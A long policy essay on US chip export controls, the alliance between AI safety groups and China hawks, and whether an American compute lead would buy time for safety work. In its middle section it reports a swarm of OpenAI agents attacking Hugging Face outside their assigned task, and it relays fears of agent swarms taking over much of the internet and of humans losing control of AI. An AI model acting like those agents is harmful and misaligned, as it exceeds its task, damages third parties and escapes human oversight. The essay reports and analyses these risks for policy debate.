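Any treaty to limit AI training would need a way to detect cheating. Code is easy to hide, but a very large training run needs a building full of chips and as much power as a small city. Inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were could ask what the largest clusters were doing. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that tags letting governments track the location and use of chips would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause, and would incidentally make smuggling much harder.

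The Chip Security Act would supply only part of such a system. Its location checks would not show what a chip computes. The act covers exported chips, so it would give Washington information about data centres in Malaysia but would not help Beijing monitor those in Texas. China would be unlikely to accept one-sided inspections, so negotiators would have to extend the checks to American companies, which the bill's sponsors have not proposed.

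Denying China chips also makes its AI hardware harder to track, because the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips American tags cannot track. Supporters can reply that Huawei makes very little. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, a system that tracked only American-designed chips would cover most of the world's AI compute for some years.

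Verification probably can't rest on hardware alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts more trust in people. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and he calls this the key step for checking any promise to slow down. A record of chip locations could help these evaluators confirm that a company had shown them all its large clusters.

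A safety agreement would also require persuading China to sign. Anthropic believes that safety talks go best when the United States is well ahead, because a large lead gives it influence. That is a guess about bargaining, and the opposite is also reasonable. A government that is behind may want a deal before the gap grows, or it may refuse any deal that keeps it in second place.

### A lead that leaves time for safety

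Anthropic thinks that if Chinese models catch up, competition will push companies in both countries to release products sooner, with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes that tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a similar argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* warned that every month of lead would "matter for safety too" because a tight race posed the greatest danger.

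Anthropic said little about how anyone would use the extra months that chip controls might provide until Amodei addressed the question in September 2026. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and studying them for this purpose was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can now study these failures directly. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

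Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI was speeding up the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed placing evaluators inside every leading company, then having companies in democracies coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose halting training.

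NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that in the same essay, Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", sell China no advanced chips and crack down on smuggling and distillation. Biden's national security adviser had used almost the same words about the lead in 2022. Amodei used them in a plan to slow AI development, in which the controls were supposed to give American companies the time to do so.

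### What a compute lead is worth in months

Supporters usually state the American advantage as a ratio of computing power, but safety researchers need time, so the ratio has to be converted into months. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which is close to the recent trend, a country with *r* times its rival's compute can train today what the rival will be able to train *t* months from now, where *t* = 12 × ln *r* / ln 5.

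The best-known ratios come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In late 2025 it estimated how much AI compute the US and China would each add in 2026, depending on US policy on smuggling and on the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. Alexander drew on the same work and quoted lower ratios if Nvidia sells freely, about 2 to 1 in one place and 1.7 to 1 in another.

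| Situation | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| No chip sales, no smuggling | 31 | 26 |
| No chip sales, smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 17 |
| B30A chips on sale to China | just under 4 | 10 |
| Alexander's lowest figure for open sales | 1.7 | 4 |

On these numbers, ending smuggling would add more than eight months to America's lead, and selling the B30A would leave the lead about 15 months shorter than in the best case. These results fit fairly well with what supporters say. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give America 11 times China's compute. That works out to a lead of 18 months, the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

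The lead in months is less certain than it looks, because no single training run uses all of a country's compute. Several American companies compete for the American chips, and they use many of them to serve customers or run experiments. Suppose America has ten times China's compute, and five companies in each country share it equally. Each American company would then have a lead of 17 months over each Chinese one. If Beijing instead put every Chinese chip into a single project, each American company would have only twice as much compute as that project, a lead of about five months. A government that thought it was losing might well do this.

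The Institute for Progress also counted the chips each country would add in one year, and China does better in a count of all installed chips. A count of chips inside China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

The time gained from a chip advantage also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose that training methods improve threefold a year as well, and that each improvement reaches China at once. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of ten months instead of 17. If recursive self-improvement pushed growth to a hundredfold a year, the same advantage would last six months. A reader commenting on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, similarly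 argued that a developer a million times ahead in capability may still be only a few months ahead in time. The chip advantage could therefore give safety researchers the least extra time when AI is improving fastest and they need it most.

Supporters of chip controls argue that better methods do not replace chips, because finding those methods takes experiments that need compute. Amodei made a related argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply. He wrote that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training smarter models, so they still want as many chips as before.

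The formula overstates the current lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American work.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The weakest step in the case is the assumption that companies with a lead over China will use it to make AI safer. Several companies share that lead, and they are also racing one another. A 17-month lead over DeepSeek gives OpenAI little time for safety work if Google is three weeks behind. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Quartz interpreted his earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as arguing that the prize is too tempting for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down.

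The current government shows no wish to use the lead to slow down either. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed Amodei's call and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A May 2026 paper from Anthropic itself describes no laboratory slowing down. In the future the company hoped for, America's lead is large in 2028 and still growing because of compute, better methods and new customers, and democracies have time to set rules. Chhabra spoke to the senators about extending American dominance and never said that a lead would give developers time for safety.

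In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities count, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. This last question is the most awkward for Amodei because he himself warns about loss of control.

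Another problem is that Amodei wants an extra year or two, but ChinaTalk measured an American lead of only about half a year. If American companies stopped advancing for a year while Chinese ones kept their pace, America would end up behind. His plan therefore needs a wider lead, a Chinese slowdown, or some reason to think that slowing down would shrink the lead less than it seems.

ChinaTalk offers such a reason when it compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, since they distil American models, copy methods that already work and buy similar training data. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before release, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Cutting compute also slows companies less than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times more of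 it. By the formula above, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about five months. This is the best reply to the problem of size, though the two measures do different things. A release delay protects the public from untested products, but the companies can keep building more capable models in private, and Amodei fears those as well.

Ordinary safety rules would use up far less of the American lead. Alexander estimates that the testing and disclosure in laws such as California's SB 53, plus the audits advocates might seek next, would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. Losing 2 per cent of compute would shorten the lead by four or five days, or about three weeks if he were wrong by a factor of five. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that rules also slow companies down. It gives the example of Facebook, where it says lawyers make up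 about 2.5 per cent of staff but slow the company by much more than that. The objection is fair, but the delay is hard to quantify. Yet a rule that delayed every American model by three months would still shorten the lead by less than half as much as smuggling does in the table, so people who oppose such rules for fear of China ought to care more about smuggled chips.

Chip controls do not give a company a reason to slow down when its competitors do not. Supporters reply that the law should make all of them slow down. In June 2026 Amodei backed the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH acts and, in the same essay, called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a duty to pace the frontier, while insisting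 that America maintain its export controls. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators in before any law required it. But the chip bills in the defense package contain none of these duties. They could lengthen the American lead, and each company would still decide whether to use the time for safety or to get ahead of the others.

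## The case for working with hawks to win votes

Someone who doubts that chip controls make AI safer can still think it wise to campaign for them. On this view, a safety group that helps China hawks pass their bills earns contacts, goodwill and a reputation for seriousness, and can use these later when it asks for oversight of American developers. No leader of a safety advocacy group appears to have made the whole argument in public, since a lobbyist gains little by revealing that he supports an ally's bill to get help with something else later. But leaders have stated parts of the argument, and their critics have attacked other parts.

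### Counting votes

The argument starts from the number of Republican votes a bill needs. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so they chose the committee chairmen and decided which bills reached the floor. In 2025 they had 53 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote, so an oversight bill with every Democrat behind it would still have needed 13 Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would have taken 67 Senate votes, including 20 Republicans. A veto is less likely if the measure is attached to the annual defense bill, but then a group needs allies on the armed services committees, which write that bill. Cotton and Banks both sit on the Senate committee.

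Hawks in the two parties already worked together on China. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), published on the day of Trump's inauguration, described "dueling alliances across party lines" over chip exports, with national security hawks on one side. By November 2026 the agreement was broader. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, criticised the case for the controls but called opposition to chip sales one of the very few positions uniting Democrats and Republicans.

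The next step in the argument is that agreement gives advocates access. Carson, who served two terms in the House, says in Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and calls their staff "a very important audience for the work I do". An aide who covers a dozen subjects will welcome a lobbyist who can explain a performance threshold or spot a loophole in a draft. If the lobbyist's facts prove reliable over a few months, the aide will probably take his call about a different bill. That access is plausible, but an aide can listen carefully to the case for compulsory testing and still advise the senator to vote against it.

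Another version of the argument relies on political cover instead of goodwill. Any politician who votes to slow American laboratories risks being accused of letting China win. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* describes the view from Beijing: if American politicians feel pressure to slow their own laboratories, China should expect them to slow Chinese companies too, because otherwise opponents will accuse them of "handing China a victory by default". A senator who has voted to keep Blackwell chips out of China has a ready answer to that accusation. Political cover is a more reliable basis for the tactic than gratitude because it serves the senator's own interest. But although it makes voting for oversight safer, it doesn't give the senator a reason to want oversight.

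### How the leaders explain themselves

Carson came closest to linking the two subjects in January 2026, when he described his election spending to Roll Call. He and Chris Stewart hoped to raise $50 million for their political network and planned to back candidates who believe "we shouldn't sell our best chips to China" and who also want "reasonable guardrails around AI". The pairing could be tactical, since a Republican candidate can easily accept the chip condition and may then find the guardrails less alarming, but it is equally consistent with Carson simply wanting both.

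Other evidence suggests that he does want both. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk to AI researchers and policy specialists, Carson (2025) admitted that he could not judge how capable China was. Some hardware experts, he said, thought even a rich state with brilliant engineers might need 15 or 20 years to reproduce the West's chipmaking technology. If they were right, he thought export controls looked much more worthwhile. According to Audible's description of the podcast interview *Sharing AI's Bounty*, he also stressed the controls as a way to keep the West's advantage in compute.

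In the same 2025 talk, Carson stated a serious objection to his own tactic. He said the race framework had taken hold in both parties, and that the need to win had become "the strongest argument one can make against reasonable guardrails" at home. He added that arms races are usually ruinously expensive and pointless. He compared the problem to climate policy, where opponents ask why America should cut its emissions if China will not, and he asked what winning an AI race would mean. Yet he had appealed to the same race that April, in his letter about the H20 chip. Perhaps he thought that officials already believed in the race, so he might as well use their belief to get the chips restricted. Each such appeal risks making the belief more respectable when others use it to argue against regulation.

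ArcaMax reports that one of the most popular ways Republicans use the race with China is to argue for less regulation. Brett Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any oversight law, and Wilkins counts him among the most conservative China hawks. In *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, Guthrie rejected Europe's approach to AI, saying "We are in a race with China to innovate", and warned that a patchwork of state laws would give adversaries an opportunity. A safety group that wins his trust on chips would still have to persuade him that rules for American developers do not help China.

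The leaders tend to leave China out when they explain how Congress will come to regulate AI. Carson told Roll Call that voters' worries, especially about jobs and children's safety, would eventually create the momentum. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, ARI's vice-president for communications, Chris MacKenzie, told Woolf he was optimistic because members of Congress are worried about "their jobs, their families, their kids". Steinhauser, who later signed the June 2026 letter on chip exports, traced the right's unease about AI to the evangelical belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Even if these men see working with hawks as a way to win oversight, they evidently do not see it as the main way.

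### What the polls can and cannot support

Independent polling supports them on public opinion. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll were concerned or very concerned about AI. Roughly three-quarters said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, and about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement. Carson told his 2025 audience that every poll showed 70 to 90 per cent of Americans sceptical of AI and eager to see it heavily regulated. The Quinnipiac figures support him on concern, but wanting "more involvement" is milder than wanting heavy regulation, and the share of Republicans who want even that is below his range.

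The groups' own polls deserve less weight because a sponsor picks the questions, their order and the results to publicise. For example, when Rocco used figures on lethal force and surveillance from ARI's 2026 national poll to promote chip controls, he gave neither a sample size nor the full wording of the questions. The question on lethal force was also likely to get a one-sided answer, since few people would tell an interviewer that they want machines to decide alone whom to kill.

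Polls of voters are a poor test of this tactic. If six in ten Republicans already want the government to do more, the support still missing is from Republican officeholders, who answer to the president as well as to their voters. For example, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed making AI companies adopt child safety protocols. AP reports that the Trump administration helped block his bill, while the White House argued that a patchwork of excessive regulation could handicap the country against China. A defender of the alliance could reply that this is why hawks are worth courting, since they are among the few Republicans who have already defied Trump on AI policy.

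The belief that talking about China makes lawmakers more receptive to AI oversight seems to rest on experience and anecdote. That evidence may be sound, but outsiders can't easily check it. A message test could give some Republican aides a China argument for an oversight bill and others a safety argument, then compare what they recommended. ARI cited no test like this when it promoted the chip bills.

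### The charge of opportunism

Political operatives can usually tell when a group has changed its message for convenience. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* in May 2025, when groups that had tailored their message to the Biden administration were suddenly promising to beat China. He thought the timing alone gave them away. A new administration hears such promises from everyone. A group that had passed for a neutral expert then looks like a political actor, and a clumsy one if it calls a project "America First" merely because it takes place in America. Four months later, Carson and Oren Cass used that label for the GAIN AI Act, which it suited better than most projects because the bill put American customers first in the queue.

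Leicht also argued that a party will believe converts only if they give something up, usually the other party's trust. Democrats were then looking for an alternative to Trump's technology policy. If they came to see AI safety as part of the Republican programme, they might reject it by reflex, and the groups could lose Democratic support before gaining any from Republicans. He also worried that staff who keep asking what will please the present Congress may stop developing ideas that a later one would accept.

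These warnings fit the chip campaign less closely than they seem to. Leicht was writing about flattering the administration, but the groups opposed its export policy by backing the chip bills. The bills were also unlikely to make Democrats see AI safety as a Republican cause, since their co-sponsors included Elizabeth Warren and Bill Foster. Leicht also exempts groups that have long taken a hard line on Chinese competition, and says they should make the most of that position. Carson has a fair claim to the exemption because he called for tough controls while Biden was still president. The Action Fund's claim is weaker because its language has changed so much since 2023.

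But Leicht also lists causes that do not fit naturally into the Republican programme, including extensive oversight of frontier laboratories and less adversarial treaties with China. A group can therefore be entirely sincere about chips and still get nothing it wants from the goodwill it builds with hawks. Sincerity may even make this worse, if hawks conclude that the group supports their bills on the merits and expects no favour in return.

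AI safety groups' funding makes them easier to distrust. Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that by September 2025, senior officials were tracking this funding and readily dismissing advice they could link to the movement's major donors. Roll Call notes that ARI reports support from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook, so an official who wanted to dismiss its case for chip controls could easily point to its donors.

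### Allies that a group cannot steer

That September essay is about a mass movement, with little on hawks, so its argument only partly applies to them. Leicht fears that a popular campaign for AI safety would attract people with other grievances, such as lost jobs or dislike of technology companies, and soon be taken over by them. He also thinks supporters would keep making outdated demands. A movement built in 2023 around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Hawks do not have this second problem. They are a small group of specialists who moved from chip sales to rented computing power and chipmaking tools without much difficulty.

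The danger of capture applies better here. FDD Action led the June 2026 letter and people from the safety groups signed it, so the hawks had more say over its contents. A partner with its own staff, allies in Congress and reasons for wanting the bill does not need to adopt anyone else's agenda. Senator Banks told a forum of technology executives in March 2026 that the contest with China was "a moral fight" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who sees the contest that way may think that a legal duty that slows an American laboratory helps China.

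In October 2025 Leicht raised a more practical doubt about whether the hawks had any influence to share. He described the national security community as "atrophied" and far out of favour with the administration. Some safety advocates had placed hopes in the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose members took the prospect of AGI seriously, but he cautioned that lawmakers propose bills that are unlikely to pass to get attention, and may behave differently once they can pass one. The chip bills' progress since then has weakened his point about influence, though that progress may have resulted as much from events as from the alliance. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) attributes the Republican pledges of November 2026 to an "eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress.

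### Other ways to find Republican votes

The tactical case is also weaker if a group can reach Republicans without talking about China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Woolf traces the revolt on the right to people with different concerns. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child protection law her state had just passed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected on states' rights grounds. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon helped sink a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years. The margin exaggerates support for regulation, since senators had little reason to defend the provision once they knew it would fail. Stopping a bill is also much easier than passing one. Even so, the vote was a bigger Republican defection on AI than the hawks had produced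 by then.

Some in the movement want to build on such everyday worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that anxiety about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could get extreme risks onto the political agenda. It quotes an organiser, Alex McCoy, who says people with these worries may well "believe in Skynet" too. Public First Action has funded a related effort to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, reported in July 2026 in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The network presumably did not expect chip bills to build that support.

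Leicht would rather see safety advocates bargain with the people who want to build AI quickly. In *A Coalition For The Future*, he proposed that advocates accept federal preemption of many state laws in exchange for federal safety rules on the most powerful models. An alliance with hawks makes this bargain harder, because the technology advisers around Trump who most wanted preemption also favoured selling chips to China. An alliance with populists also makes it harder. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill along the lines Leicht had suggested, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht attributed this reaction partly to ARI's partners in the fight against preemption. He argued that unions and child safety groups would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI, and that ARI could not easily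 redirect such a broad coalition. He allowed that holding out for better terms was a reasonable bet.

Advocacy groups can instead ask both parties openly for the law they want. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group directed by Jason Green-Lowe, drafted its own AI safety legislation and lobbied Republicans and Democrats to pass it. It did not expect quick success and mainly hoped to have a bill ready when a crisis made Congress act. Advocates of this approach blame the movement's trouble with Republicans on its reliance on Biden's executive order, which won no Republican support because it didn't need Republican votes. They would endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Some of them also found Republican aides quite willing to discuss catastrophic risk in 2025, which suggests that a group may not need a China argument to get Republicans to listen. But Congress never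 passed the center's bill, and a defender of the alliance with hawks can fairly say that getting Republicans to listen is easier than winning their votes.

### The test the tactic sets itself

If the tactic works, hawks who joined safety groups on chips should later support oversight of American developers. Speeches about the dangers of AI are weaker evidence of this than co-sponsoring an oversight bill that has a real chance of passing, or voting against preemption when the president wants it, because those acts are politically riskier for a Republican. The support should also come from lawmakers who would not have favoured oversight anyway. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first Republicans to attack the moratorium, and he would probably favour oversight if no safety group had ever mentioned chips, so his vote is no evidence for the alliance. A better test is whether Banks,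 Cotton, Ricketts, Mast and Huizenga are more likely to support oversight than Republicans who had no dealings with the groups on chip bills. If they are not, the groups will have to defend their chip campaign on the merits of the controls alone.

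## The case that the alliance speeds up the race

Even if the hawks do vote for oversight one day, the alliance may by then have made AI more dangerous. Some who think so share the safety groups' basic fear that humans could lose control of a powerful AI system, with enormous loss of life. They believe this is more likely to happen if two rival powers are hurrying to build one.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety made a similar point in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), before the center's political arm took up chip bills. The paper names the AI race as a source of catastrophic risk because companies and governments that feel they must hurry to survive will neglect shared dangers. It compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race, which may have served each side's short-term interests but left humanity worse off.

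### From a trade rule to a skipped test

Critics argue that when Washington denies Chinese companies chips and announces that it means to stay ahead, officials in Beijing conclude that America wants to hold China down and would exploit a decisive lead in AI. Those officials also stop expecting American laboratories to slow down for safety, since a country set on winning has little reason to. They press Chinese companies to go faster, and Chinese researchers who want more caution lose influence. American officials then cite the Chinese effort as proof that the race was real all along. Both sides look for ways to save time, and one way is to test models less before release.

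In the United States, the need to win has also become an argument against almost any proposed rule, as ARI's own president has complained. When Senator Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer. On that view, a rule that slows an American company makes the world less safe even if it prevents accidents.

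There is less evidence for the steps in the argument that involve Beijing. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025 where a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This was a single remark, and it was a complaint about the plan's talk of dominance, not about chip controls.

A critic who objects only to the language of winning asks much less of the safety groups than one who objects to the chip controls themselves. A group can stop talking about winning at any time and still support the same bill as a way to keep dangerous technology in few hands. But Chinese officials may find the controls hostile however politely Americans defend them.

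### A race that may not exist yet

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has argued for years that belief in the race could help create it. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk of a race as a danger separate from any actual race, because such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. In a later essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves.

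He does not claim that AI will turn out to be weak. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the assumptions behind the strongest version of the story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its advantage for good. He grants that such a turning point is plausible but disputes that China is rushing towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first.

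Much of the supporting evidence comes from a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state project to build AGI would also require pooling the country's compute, which the government has not done.

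This evidence has limits. Chief executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a government would be unlikely to announce a secret project in a five-year plan. The chip controls may also explain part of what Transformer found. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told it that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A hawk could fairly reply that the controls are keeping China from racing, and that selling it more chips might start the race.

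### A correction in a newsletter

The Center for AI Safety has already faced a complaint of this kind about its own writing, and accepted it. In August 2023 it wrote in its newsletter that the United States and China had been competing for AI chips for years, and that "China" had tried to keep its access by smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. A safety researcher wrote in to object that different Chinese companies and officials had done these things for different reasons, and that Nvidia, an American company, had designed the chips that fell just under the limit. The researcher also pointed out that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chip supply than about Alibaba's, and argued that careless shorthand encourages an us-against-them attitude in which people reason badly and overlook deals that would benefit both sides.

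The newsletter's staff agreed, rewrote the passage to name Nvidia, and dropped the sentence about two countries competing. They also said they avoided recommending a "race with China", since a competitive mindset could justify cutting corners on safety and make cooperation harder. In the public discussion that followed, one participant defended the shorthand, replying that companies pay taxes to their home country, obey its laws and would give it strategic assets in a conflict, so it is reasonable to see them as part of a national contest.

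Two years later, the Action Fund promoted the Chip Security Act by describing Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. It technically kept the 2023 promise, because its endorsement named particular users of smuggled chips and did not call for a race. But the endorsement would still give readers much the same us-against-them picture that the newsletter's staff had tried to avoid.

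### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think a race to superintelligence could end badly for the United States in several ways. China might win, or the race could lead to war. The race would push governments to hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Weaker nuclear states that were losing ground might find this especially tempting, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides in a crisis could believe they would win.

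If one side seemed about to build superintelligence, the other might strike first. Rendall and colleagues find this hard to imagine today, because most policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would not risk nuclear war over it. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

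Their greatest fear is that nobody would control the AGI that a race produced. Developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, so a race would leave less time for safety research and draw money and staff away from it. Secrecy would increase, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" because they could not accept falling behind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so a leading figure on the safety groups' side has described the danger about as starkly as the critics do.

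Supporters of chip controls hope that a comfortable American lead would remove this pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposed to "cash in" part of the lead for extra safety work and then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that Beijing would then either give way or fall at an acceptable cost. He also assumed that Washington would want a safety agreement, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

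None of this is an argument for selling China more chips. Rendall and colleagues mention the controls mainly as evidence of American intentions. They take the repeated loosening, including the H200 sales, as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted "a racing posture". This implies that tight controls are part of such a posture, but they do not show that the controls have pushed China into a race, and they think China does not yet appear to be in one. They expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that happens, the controls would no longer help, but the resentment they caused might remain.

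Their main proposal is for Washington to share whatever it learns about making AI safe, since no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. Washington did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A group could support both this proposal and chip bills such as the Chip Security Act without contradiction, and the sharing might offset some of the hostility.

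### Critics with other fears

The American socialist magazine Jacobin criticises the policy without relying on fears of runaway AI. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had been key players in Biden's chip controls. In another Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024), he said that effective altruism, a related movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, was nowhere more dangerous than in its escalation of economic hostility towards China.

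People close to the movement debated the first article in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One commenter rejected its claim that the controls had devastated supply chains, saying that China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market and most chip plants had spare capacity. The same commenter disputed that Eric Schmidt was a longtermist, and said that if anything he had done a lot to speed up AI, but conceded that CSET had been a major contributor to the 2022 controls and called the rise in tensions with China "fairly concerning". Another participant argued that if people influenced by the movement keep doing harmful things, outsiders should think worse of it, whatever those people call themselves. A later comment replied that Schmidt had never adopted the movement's philosophy and seemed to see AGI, like a nuclear bomb, as something America should have before its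 competitors.

Davis's wider objection does not depend on what motivated the 2022 rule. A reader who doubts that AI could escape human control sees no safety benefit in denying China chips, so worse relations with China would be enough to make the policy a mistake in that reader's view.

By August 2026, Jacobin had shifted the blame to Silicon Valley. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accuses the industry of using fear of China to shield itself from regulation. This accusation fits the alliance less well, because ARI wants to regulate the same companies and Nvidia opposed the chip bills. It applies to the safety groups only indirectly, in that if their letters make the story of a race more believable, the companies can use that story too.

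Some foreign policy specialists doubt that anyone can win the race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line, and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, includes contributions from the scholar of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection warns that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies extreme AI risk, reached much the same conclusion.

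### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps show where the disagreement lies. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

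Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two evenly matched teams both choose a safety level of 0.9. Each expects 0.5 × 0.9 from its own success and 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) from its rival's, which adds up to 0.9 − 0.45*e*. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7 and its chance of winning rises to 0.7, it expects 0.76 − 0.27*e*. With these odds, which are invented for illustration, the team gains from the cut once *e* exceeds about 0.78. The table also shows what happens when the rival cuts its safety too.

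| Safety choices | What the team expects | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.6 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.45*e* | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Only the team cuts to 0.7 | 0.76 − 0.27*e* | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
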